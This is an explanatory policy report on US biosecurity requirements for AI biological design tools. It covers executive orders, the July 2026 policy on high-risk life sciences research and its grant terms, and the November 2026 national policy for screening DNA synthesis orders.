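# Biosecurity requirements for AI biological design tools and the reach of executive orders

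## Biological AI models, executive orders and who is bound today

Biological design tools are AI models, trained mainly on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, that predict or design biological molecules or genomes. Researchers use them to find drugs, develop vaccines and interpret mutations. The same abilities could help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous, so governments have begun to debate who should have to test these models, report on them or restrict them. In the United States, most of the rules so far have come from the president through executive orders, which are written directions to federal agencies. These orders apply to people outside government mainly when those people take federal money. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that gives AI developers general biosecurity duties, and a company that builds a biological model with private money has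 almost no federal duties specific to that model.

### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists used to spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and it beat earlier methods by enough to win its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. AlphaFold does not design proteins itself, but a designer with a thousand candidates can use it to predict their shapes and send only the few that look right to the laboratory.

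In February 2025, the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Evo 2, a model that works on whole genomes. They trained it on more than 128,000 genomes from across the living world to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Researchers can compare how probable the model finds a normal gene and a mutated copy, and a sharp drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. CSIS reports that, for one gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was about 90 percent accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. Researchers can also have the model keep predicting letters to generate DNA that no organism has ever carried.

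General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn mainly from text and code, and they mostly give biologists advice, such as explaining a protocol or working out why an experiment failed. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The usual worry about these models is that a novice could get expert help with a known pathogen, while the usual worry about design tools is that a capable team could make something worse than anything found in nature. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, expected the danger to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programs, because making and delivering a biological agent remained hard.

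The two kinds of model also differ in training cost and in who builds them, which matters for drafting a rule. Moulange and colleagues used the popular protein model RoseTTAFold as their example. Training it took eight graphics chips four weeks and at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. Training GPT-4, then the strongest chatbot, reportedly cost $63 million, about six thousand times as much. A rule aimed at huge training runs would cover GPT-4 but miss RoseTTAFold. The largest biological models have grown a lot since then, but academic laboratories and start-ups all over the world still build these tools, and many publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, for anyone to copy and alter.

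Policy writers therefore tend to treat the two separately. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has separate sections on general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools. But the distinction is getting harder to maintain, because a general-purpose model can operate a design tool for its user, and some laboratories now let AI run experiments with little human help. A law that defines only one kind of model could easily fail to cover the two used together.

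### From a file to a physical agent

A biological design tool produces a file. Before the design can infect or poison anyone, somebody has to make the DNA or RNA it specifies, assemble the pieces, get them working in cells and test the result. Many designs will fail along the way. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated November 16) notes that a design may not be viable, and that nobody can know whether it has any practical use until someone has made and evaluated it.

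The later steps on this path predate the AI tools. Scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the recognition that gene synthesis could be used for harm as well as medicine to that event. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. They ordered fragments of its DNA from a commercial company, received them by mail and joined them in the laboratory. Both teams copied natural viruses, whereas biological design tools change the first step by proposing sequences not found in nature.

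A government could attach a rule at several points on the path:

- **Data and training.** It could limit access to the most sensitive pathogen data, or make developers test a model for dangerous abilities.
- **Release.** It could make developers check who their users are, or keep the weights private. This only works before publication, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
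- **The DNA order.** It could make suppliers check the sequence and the customer before they ship anything. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, need a rule of their own because their owners can skip the supplier.
- **Assembly and testing.** It could license the laboratory, restrict particular organisms or require a review before the experiment starts.

The choice of where to regulate is partly about whom to burden. A rule on training or release affects every user of a model, and nearly all of them want to develop a drug or a better crop. A rule on DNA orders affects only people who are making something, but the supplier must then recognize a dangerous sequence that may not resemble anything on its list of known threats. Moulange and colleagues, who set out 25 possible measures, thought tool development was a poor target for regulation because nobody could yet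 say well which properties make a tool dangerous. They preferred measures such as controlled access and the screening of orders, but also supported testing the models.

### Statutes, orders and grant terms

How much force any of these rules would have depends on the legal form it takes.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone within its terms |
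| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Everyone within its terms |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; outsiders only where a statute, contract or grant term gives it force |
| Guidance | An agency | Nobody directly; it is advice |
| Grant term | A funding agency, with a recipient who accepts it | The recipient, and often those it passes money to |

Executive orders are what people most often misread. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a good example. Nearly every duty it imposes falls on a federal official. Developers are partners in a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to their models. The framework's benchmarks concern hacking, not biology, and the section that sets it out disclaims any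 authority for a mandatory license or permit. The standard closing provisions require agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so it gives them no power that Congress has withheld, and "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it provides no money. The order also creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court.

An executive order can still reach a university laboratory through the terms of its federal funding. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. The White House followed it on July 20, 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which gives funding agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance and change the terms of their awards. The National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of American medical research, notified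 its grantees on July 28, 2026 in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The president's direction binds a university only when the university accepts the money and the terms that come with it. According to the policy's first footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by every American entity.

Guidance is weaker still. The government revised its 2010 advice to DNA suppliers on screening orders in the Federal Register (2023), but a supplier could ignore it without breaking any law. In April 2024 the White House made screening a grant term, requiring anyone who took federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screened. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes this requirement.

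Rules like that framework are fragile. It rested on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as the Center for Health Security notes in *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. The May 2025 order then instructed agencies to revise or replace the framework. Executive orders bind agencies, but the agencies did not do this until November 2026, 15 months past the deadline by the count in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

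Voluntary pledges do not belong in the table. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Arc Institute and Stanford, which built Evo 2 with Nvidia, did not sign the accord.

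### Two laws that bind everyone

Two bodies of federal law apply equally to private companies and to universities with grants. Congress wrote both with organisms, toxins and human conduct in mind.

The first is the criminal ban on biological weapons, in section 175 of title 18 of the United States Code. Knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon is punishable by up to life in prison. The ban also covers attempts, conspiracies and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization do any of these things. It is not limited to a list of agents, and its definition of a biological agent includes bioengineered and synthesized material, so a pathogen newly designed by a model would qualify. A person who uses a design tool to plan an attack may well be guilty of an attempt before any DNA arrives. The ban does not cover a developer who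 publishes a model that a stranger later abuses, because the developer made no agent and did not intend one to be used as a weapon.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates specific agents and toxins, even when they are held for an innocent purpose. The health and agriculture departments list those that pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, and CSIS counts 63 of them. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of them. The government vets the staff who will have access, inspects the premises and can impose penalties. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a file containing its sequence or a model that could generate the file.

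The list has an obvious weakness when AI is used to design organisms, because a new organism that is not a version of anything listed needs no registration, however dangerous it might be. CSIS made the same criticism of DNA screening based on official lists, which fails once a tool creates an agent that is not on them. CSIS also judged in 2025 that designing such an organism was considerably beyond the AI of the day. The urgency of the problem therefore depends on what the models can do.

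Export controls are also binding law, but they are poorly suited to these tools. Moulange and colleagues found in 2023 that the Commerce Department's rules exempted most software that its makers had posted publicly, while the State Department's rules had no matching exemption for information on the internet. It was unclear how the two sets of rules applied to an openly published protein model.

### The position in December 2026

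The main federal steps, in order, are these:

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of large models and a plan for DNA screening.
- January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- May 5, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14292, on dangerous biological research and DNA screening.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary framework for advanced models.
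- July 20, 2026: the White House issues the policy on high-risk life sciences research.
- September 29, 2026: six companies sign the voluntary accord.
- November 5, 2026: the White House issues a national policy on screening DNA orders.

No measure still in force places a general duty on model developers. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI, in general or in the biological sciences. It also finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Select Agent Program. The November screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

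A start-up could train a genome model with investors' money and post the weights online. No federal biosecurity rule would require it to test the model first, report it or withhold it. If the start-up then built one of the model's designs, whether the weapons ban prohibited this would depend on its purpose, and the Select Agent rules would apply if the design were a listed agent. It may buy the DNA from a supplier that does no screening.

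Now suppose that a university team with a federal grant trains the same model. The July policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including work that designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part, such as an institution in a country that the government regards as a threat. But the grant brings restrictions on laboratory work. The government will not fund a proposal to build what the model designed if the result would count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and once the screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, the team will have to buy its DNA from certified suppliers.

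The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) finds that biosecurity duties are spread across dozens of agencies with little central coordination, and that no federal body has the primary mandate of detecting and preventing biological threats at home. Congress could change that, or it could write the two 2026 policies into statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could also continue to defer to the executive branch.

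## The case for requirements attached to federal research money

A government that funds research can refuse to fund work it considers too dangerous and attach conditions to the rest. The Trump administration built its rules for biological laboratories on this idea. Their main target is dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a virus, bacterium or toxin more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. When the White House released its policy on this research in July 2026, a joint statement published by HHS, the federal health department, described the aim as "ensuring that taxpayer dollars are never used to support" such research.

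Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), argued in a Wall Street Journal article that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue at all, that everyone in biomedical research has to assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should answer for how they do it (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*). When he announced the policy for NIH in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

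This route is also fast, because it needs no new act of Congress. Two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May 2025, NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Both the order and the later policy cite a provision Congress had already passed in an appropriations act for 2023.

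The method is not new either. NIH issued its first guidelines for research with recombinant DNA (DNA cut and joined in the laboratory) nearly 50 years ago. Universities follow the current version because it is a term of their awards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. A table comparing the two lists the same legal basis for both (NIH, 2026). Because NIH pays for so much of the country's medical research, few university biology departments can ignore its terms.

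A grant application also describes a planned experiment, so the funding agency can object before anyone makes a dangerous organism.

### Executive Order 14292, section by section

The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) is about experiments on pathogens and never mentions artificial intelligence. Trump said he signed it because the Biden administration had overseen such experiments too loosely at home and had paid for life sciences research in China.

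Section 3 contains the funding ban, which is stricter abroad than at home. It directs agencies to end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Other life sciences research in those places also loses its funding if it could reasonably threaten public health, public safety or national security. Inside the United States, the order called for a suspension at least until a new policy was ready. Agency heads could make exceptions but had to report them to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

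NIH carried this out in a notice of June 18, 2025, which the University of Maine quotes on its research compliance page. The agency said it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the rest, including collaborations that received no money. It also told grantees to review their ongoing work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article on the rules, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

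Section 4 gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the main policy then in force, which dated from 2024. Under that policy, as NIH's *NOT-OD-25-061* describes it, a researcher flagged work that might fall into one of two risk categories, and a review entity at the researcher's institution decided whether it did. The order called for more independent, top-down oversight, with audits and penalties. It also set a separate deadline for new rules on screening DNA orders. The government stopped the research within weeks of the order, but OSTP did not approve the replacement policy until July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the 120 days ran out in early September 2025.

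Section 5 addresses research that the government does not fund, which a funding rule does not cover. It gave OSTP 180 days, until about November 1, 2025, to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. If existing law gave the government too little power to do this, OSTP also had to propose legislation by the same date. The July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, still leaves the options to an interagency working group and addresses the need for a statute in a footnote.

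Section 6 requires institutions that receive federal money to report their dangerous gain-of-function research, including, as far as the law permits, research that others fund. The public is supposed to be able to see which projects the government has stopped.

Section 7 lists four terms for every life sciences contract and grant. The recipient has to:

- agree that its compliance is material to the government's decision to pay
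- certify that it takes no part in risky research abroad that breaks the order
- accept that a researcher's violation may count as the employer's own
- accept that a violation can end its current funding and bar it from new life sciences grants for up to five years.

### What counts as dangerous under the July 2026 policy

The July policy turned these instructions into a procedure. It covers work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

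1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules)
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other useful interventions, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
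6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research with an outcome on the list is covered only if it could also cause significant negative consequences for society, such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in farm trade. Suppose a gene therapy laboratory redesigns the shell of a harmless virus so that the virus carries a gene into muscle cells. This changes which tissues the virus can infect, which is the fifth outcome, but a virus that makes nobody ill would not normally threaten society.

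The policy's definition is broader than the order's, which covered research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. The policy adds research with a substantial risk of achieving one, and it extends the sixth outcome from people to animals and plants. It also drops the older reliance on lists of pathogens, so any agent can qualify, including one that a model has newly designed.

The government will not fund research that meets this definition. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after a special review. The policy uses "potential" to mean a non-trivial likelihood in the judgment of scientists with relevant expertise, which excludes experiments where the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely.

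### From the application to the audit

Before applying for federal life sciences money, the lead scientist must make the first judgment about whether the project meets either definition and attest to it in writing. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate.

If the project might qualify, the scientist takes it to the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the research. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application is submitted. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they also prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research, so a better-equipped laboratory is not enough to get a prohibited experiment approved.

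The agency sends these documents to an independent review body that serves the whole government. Its members are officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a critical national security need. The funding agency makes the final decision. The term "independent third-party" overstates the body's independence, since the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials, but the arrangement does take the review away from the agency that wants to fund the project.

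After the award, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. If it turns out that the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Most projects will never reach the review body, because the researcher will attest that they raise no concern. The policy calls this a negative attestation, and the system depends on these being honest and competent. The review body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of them each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could check very few. Since every application for a federal life sciences grant includes the attestation, auditing close to a quarter would be an enormous job for one panel.

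### The penalties

The False Claims Act lets the government sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money and recover three times its losses. A false statement counts only if it is material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. The July policy directs agencies to have every recipient confirm in advance that compliance is material, so that materiality is easier to prove in a lawsuit. A scientist who signs an attestation knowing it to be false could expose the university to a suit over the whole grant.

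The policy lists three of the four award terms in the order. It leaves out the certification about research abroad, which the order still directs agencies to require.

The other penalties apply even if no one lied. A scientist who fails to recognize and report unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and so can the scientist's institution. Losing that money would be ruinous for a large research university, so the threat is a strong deterrent, but an agency might hesitate to carry it out because hundreds of unrelated projects would lose funding too.

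### Where computer work ends and laboratory work begins

The July policy added a paragraph on computational research, which the order did not address. According to the U.S. government, purely computational work "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Such work includes developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The exception for entities of concern applies to research in a country of concern and to research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern.

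The policy applies in full when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an actual agent resulting from computational research and the work would meet either definition.

Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a genome model on viral sequences. It has the model generate thousands of new viral genomes, ranks them by computer, and publishes the ranking and the model's weights. Some of the designs might be dangerous if anyone made them. The policy does not prohibit any of this, because the team has produced only files. If a partner laboratory in a country of concern did part of the training, the government could not fund the project, even though nobody would handle a virus.

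Now suppose the same team applies for a second grant to build one of the designs, a version of a human respiratory virus that the model predicts will escape people's existing immunity. The government will not fund the project, because it aims at the second outcome on the list and the virus could cause an epidemic. The definition includes research that merely seeks a listed outcome, so the project is covered even though a model proposed the sequence, and even if the prediction proves wrong.

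The clause does not exempt computational laboratories from the paperwork. The policy counts genomics and bioinformatics as life sciences research, and funded institutions must check all their life sciences research against its definitions. The team in the first example would probably still have to submit an attestation. It should be easy for the team to determine that its work falls outside the definition, which requires research with a biological agent, because a computer file is not a biological agent.

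There is a good argument for applying the requirements at the first point where someone could make a physical agent, because this leaves alone the many researchers who use AI biological design tools for medicine or agriculture. But a company with no federal money could download a federally funded university team's designs and build an agent from them, and the terms of the university's grant would not bind the company. The policy also does not require the university to test its model or consider withholding it before publication.

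Funding agencies could try to write such duties into their grants, as they are doing for laboratory work. The July policy provides only for monitoring, by an interagency group that OSTP will convene to follow developments where AI and biology meet. So far the administration has used its power as a funder to control what people build from a model's designs, but not the model itself.

### Research that somebody else pays for

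An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding, even a single grant, must check all of its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work that a charity or company pays for. If it finds dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research funded from other sources, it must report that research every year to its main federal life sciences funder. The agency treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate.

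The policy requires institutions with federal money to find and report dangerous gain-of-function research that the government does not fund, but it does not forbid that research. Institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to develop procedures to prevent and stop it. A university could therefore comply while a privately funded laboratory on its campus carried out an experiment that no federal agency would support. Many universities would probably stop the experiment anyway, since the agency that reads the report also decides on their other grants.

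The rules can also apply to companies, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations. A biotechnology firm with one federal life sciences grant would have to examine its whole research program. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a client note from the law firm Butler Snow, advised institutions to start preparing without waiting for the agencies' guidance.

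Institutions that take no federal money have no duties under the policy. If they do the kinds of research it covers, they are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". That warning could persuade a start-up that hopes to win a federal contract, but it gives the government no leverage over a firm that expects never to need one. An investor-funded developer of biological models could easily be such a firm.

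### Objections from scientists

Even scientists who want stricter rules have complained that these are unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for more oversight of risky pathogen research, cautiously supported the order in May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Other experts thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. The July policy did not settle the matter, and Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

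Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further and told Reardon that the policy seemed intended to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. The penalties make this worry more credible. A scientist who is unsure about a project can declare it and face months of review, or attest that it is harmless and risk five years without funding if that proves wrong. The safest choice is to study something else, and nobody would record the research lost that way.

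The paused tuberculosis projects are the best evidence that the rules can restrict the wrong research. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics doubt that experiments on it belong in the same class as attempts to make a pandemic virus. According to 虎嗅网, the pause also halted antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. But NIH flagged all these projects in 2025 using only the order's definition, before a review body existed to assess them. Some may well resume once that body is in place.

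Another complaint is that the ban could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that shutting down such broadly defined research would impede the response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to American standards. But at home, he would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit the research. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative had welcomed the attempt to prevent misuse but warned that the order threatened research the country needs to prepare for pandemics.

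The administration replies that the ban is narrow. In its release on the policy, HHS said work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics would continue under strong safeguards, and quoted Bhattacharya as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research greatly benefits society. The government also says it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and that it has merged several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard". The policy's text gives this reply some support, because under a footnote reviewers must weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, and highly unlikely outcomes do not count.

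These replies address the fear of a general shutdown better than they address the complaint about vagueness. The policy replaces several definitions with one, but scientists still have to judge what counts as a "substantial risk" or a "non-trivial likelihood." The text gives no number or worked example for either, though agency guidance could supply some.

### What is due by January 2027

The policy's main deadlines, counted from July 20, 2026, are these:

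| Date | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Funding agencies | Set up the independent review body |
| November 17, 2026 | Funding agencies | Issue guidance to institutions |
| November 17, 2026 | Director of National Intelligence and the agriculture, state and health secretaries | Establish the list of entities of concern and publish it as appropriate |
| January 16, 2027 | Institutions with federal life sciences money | Create a review entity, name a responsible official, set internal rules and begin annual training |
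| January 16, 2027 | Funding agencies | Put the enforcement terms into awards |

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of NIH guidance, a list of entities or a working review body. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still lists the guidance as pending, though its newest entry dates from November 16, a day before the deadline. Other agencies may have issued their own guidance. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in its opening section but 120 in the section on implementation. NIH used the shorter figure in its July notice. NIH can move quickly, as it did when it issued guidance on the November policy for screening DNA orders eight days after that policy appeared.

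Universities must make their own arrangements by January 16 whether or not the guidance arrives first. They must also work out which of them need a review entity, because one passage of the policy requires one at institutions whose federally funded research could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences money. Without the list of entities, a computational laboratory with partners abroad cannot be sure whether it qualifies for the clause that protects its work.

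The wait is hardest on the scientists whose projects NIH paused in 2025. The suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place, and each project will then have to go through the new process.

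## The case for controlling DNA orders instead of models

The July policy depends on scientists to recognize a dangerous experiment and declare it. Such an experiment usually also requires someone to buy DNA, and the seller can check the order without relying on the scientist's judgment. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. Its supporters think it is a better way to deal with the biological risks of AI than controlling the models.

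A design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents screening DNA orders as a way to stop dangerous designs before that happens. A supplier can check a sequence even if it came from a foreign model or from one whose weights are already on thousands of computers. No rule on American developers could do much about either kind of model.

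Supporters also point out that most laboratories buy their DNA, so a limited number of companies see orders from a great many scientists. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit with its own DNA security program. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has American, European and Chinese members that check orders against a common database. According to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used to create biothreats*, people in the field think the consortium represents about 80 percent of the industry.

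The remaining 20 percent or so is a problem for this argument, since a dangerous customer may need only one careless supplier. AEI describes the market as "competitive and fragmented" to argue that no single company could bend the screening rules to its own advantage. Both descriptions of the market can be true if a few large firms do most of the business and many small ones share the rest. Screening can then cover most DNA quickly, but covering all of it would be much harder.

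The last argument for screening is that it leaves model research alone. A scientist who uses a model to interpret a patient's mutation would not be affected, and one who orders DNA might wait a little longer for delivery. The Biden White House announced its screening rules in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology.

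The cost also seems modest. AEI found that screening tools are generally fairly cheap, and that most of the expense is paying skilled people to examine flagged or ambiguous sequences. It compared this expense with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the American economy. That comparison depends on how many outbreaks screening would prevent, which nobody knows. But many companies already pay for screening voluntarily, so the cost is unlikely to be ruinous.

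Researchers who would have to follow the rules have been fairly supportive of them. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, whose members come from universities, industry and government, advised the White House on the subject after the May 2025 executive order and strongly supported comprehensive, verifiable screening (EBRC, 2025).

### From a supplier's word to federal verification

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Private groups took the first steps after researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that suppliers could voluntarily adopt, according to Epstein and colleagues. They describe what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

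The 2024 framework used federal research money to push suppliers further. Its buying rule was due to start on April 26, 2025, and a buyer could meet it by checking the supplier's website for a declaration that it followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024).

Suppliers could screen orders with commercial software, open-source software or a program of their own, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They had to check each order in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) for "sequences of concern", meaning sequences linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

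Stricter terms were due on October 13, 2026, when the minimum length screened would fall from 200 nucleotides to 50. Rutgers told its researchers that the definition of a sequence of concern would also widen, from sequences of regulated agents to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from. The wider definition was the change that mattered for AI-designed organisms.

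The framework's buying rule was due to take effect nine days before President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for creating uncertainty over the framework's status instead of strengthening oversight. AEI, by contrast, wrote that companies serving federally funded researchers already had to screen to comply with Trump's order. When specialists disagree about whether a rule is in force, a supplier that wants to save money can assume it is not.

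The administration restated its commitment to screening in the short biosecurity section of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, and enforcing this instead of relying on voluntary attestation. It also recommended that OSTP convene government and industry to develop a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. At present, a supplier may not know that another company has turned a customer away.

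Besides screening, the same section of the plan recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, work with security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain evaluations of AI for national security risks. But only the recommendation on buying DNA came with a call for enforcement. The plan was a list of recommended policies, so it created no duties by itself.

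CSIS also recommended both, asking that CAISI evaluate the most advanced biological design tools, including noncommercial ones, and that the government develop a standard screening system that uses AI. Someone can accept the whole argument for screening and still want the government to test models. People disagree about whether screening is good enough to make rules on models unnecessary.

### What NSTM-6 requires

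On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which replaces the 2024 framework. Once fully in force, it will also replace the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance to suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, which trains research staff.

The policy divides the work among several parties:

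| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences money | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from Adherent Suppliers |
| Adherent Suppliers | Submit orders to a verified screener, check customers, report concerns and keep records |
| Screeners | Check sequences to NIST's standards and report flagged orders |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, verify the screeners, and test screeners and suppliers |
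| Health department, with the agriculture department | Maintain the public list of Adherent Suppliers |

The buyer's part is the simplest. Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to test an enzyme that a protein model designed. The university picks a supplier from the public list. The supplier verifies the customer (a "know your customer" check, named after the similar practice in banking) and sends the sequence to a screener that NIST has verified. If the screener finds nothing of concern, the supplier ships the DNA and keeps the records for at least eight years.

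If the screener flags the order, it reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern that it cannot resolve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Because the screener now reports too, reporting no longer depends only on a supplier that would prefer not to lose a customer. NIST will set standard procedures and deadlines for these reports.

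A reseller that does no synthesis itself can still qualify. According to the CITI Program, makers, manufacturers and outside vendors may meet the requirements individually or jointly, so the company that takes an order and the one that fills it can divide the tasks.

The policy covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, so 50 encode a piece of protein about 16 amino acids long, and most proteins are many times longer. A lower minimum lets screeners see smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but a short piece is more likely to match something harmless, because dangerous microbes share a lot of their DNA with ordinary ones. An expert may have to review each false alarm, and that review is the expensive part of screening.

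NIST's role is the largest change from 2024. It will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers by testing them with mock attacks. Under the old system, suppliers vouched for themselves, and two suppliers could both truthfully promise to screen even if one used far better software.

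The 2024 framework already covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers. NSTM-6 also requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and it allows limited offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified. The check applies each time somebody prints DNA, not just when the machine is sold.

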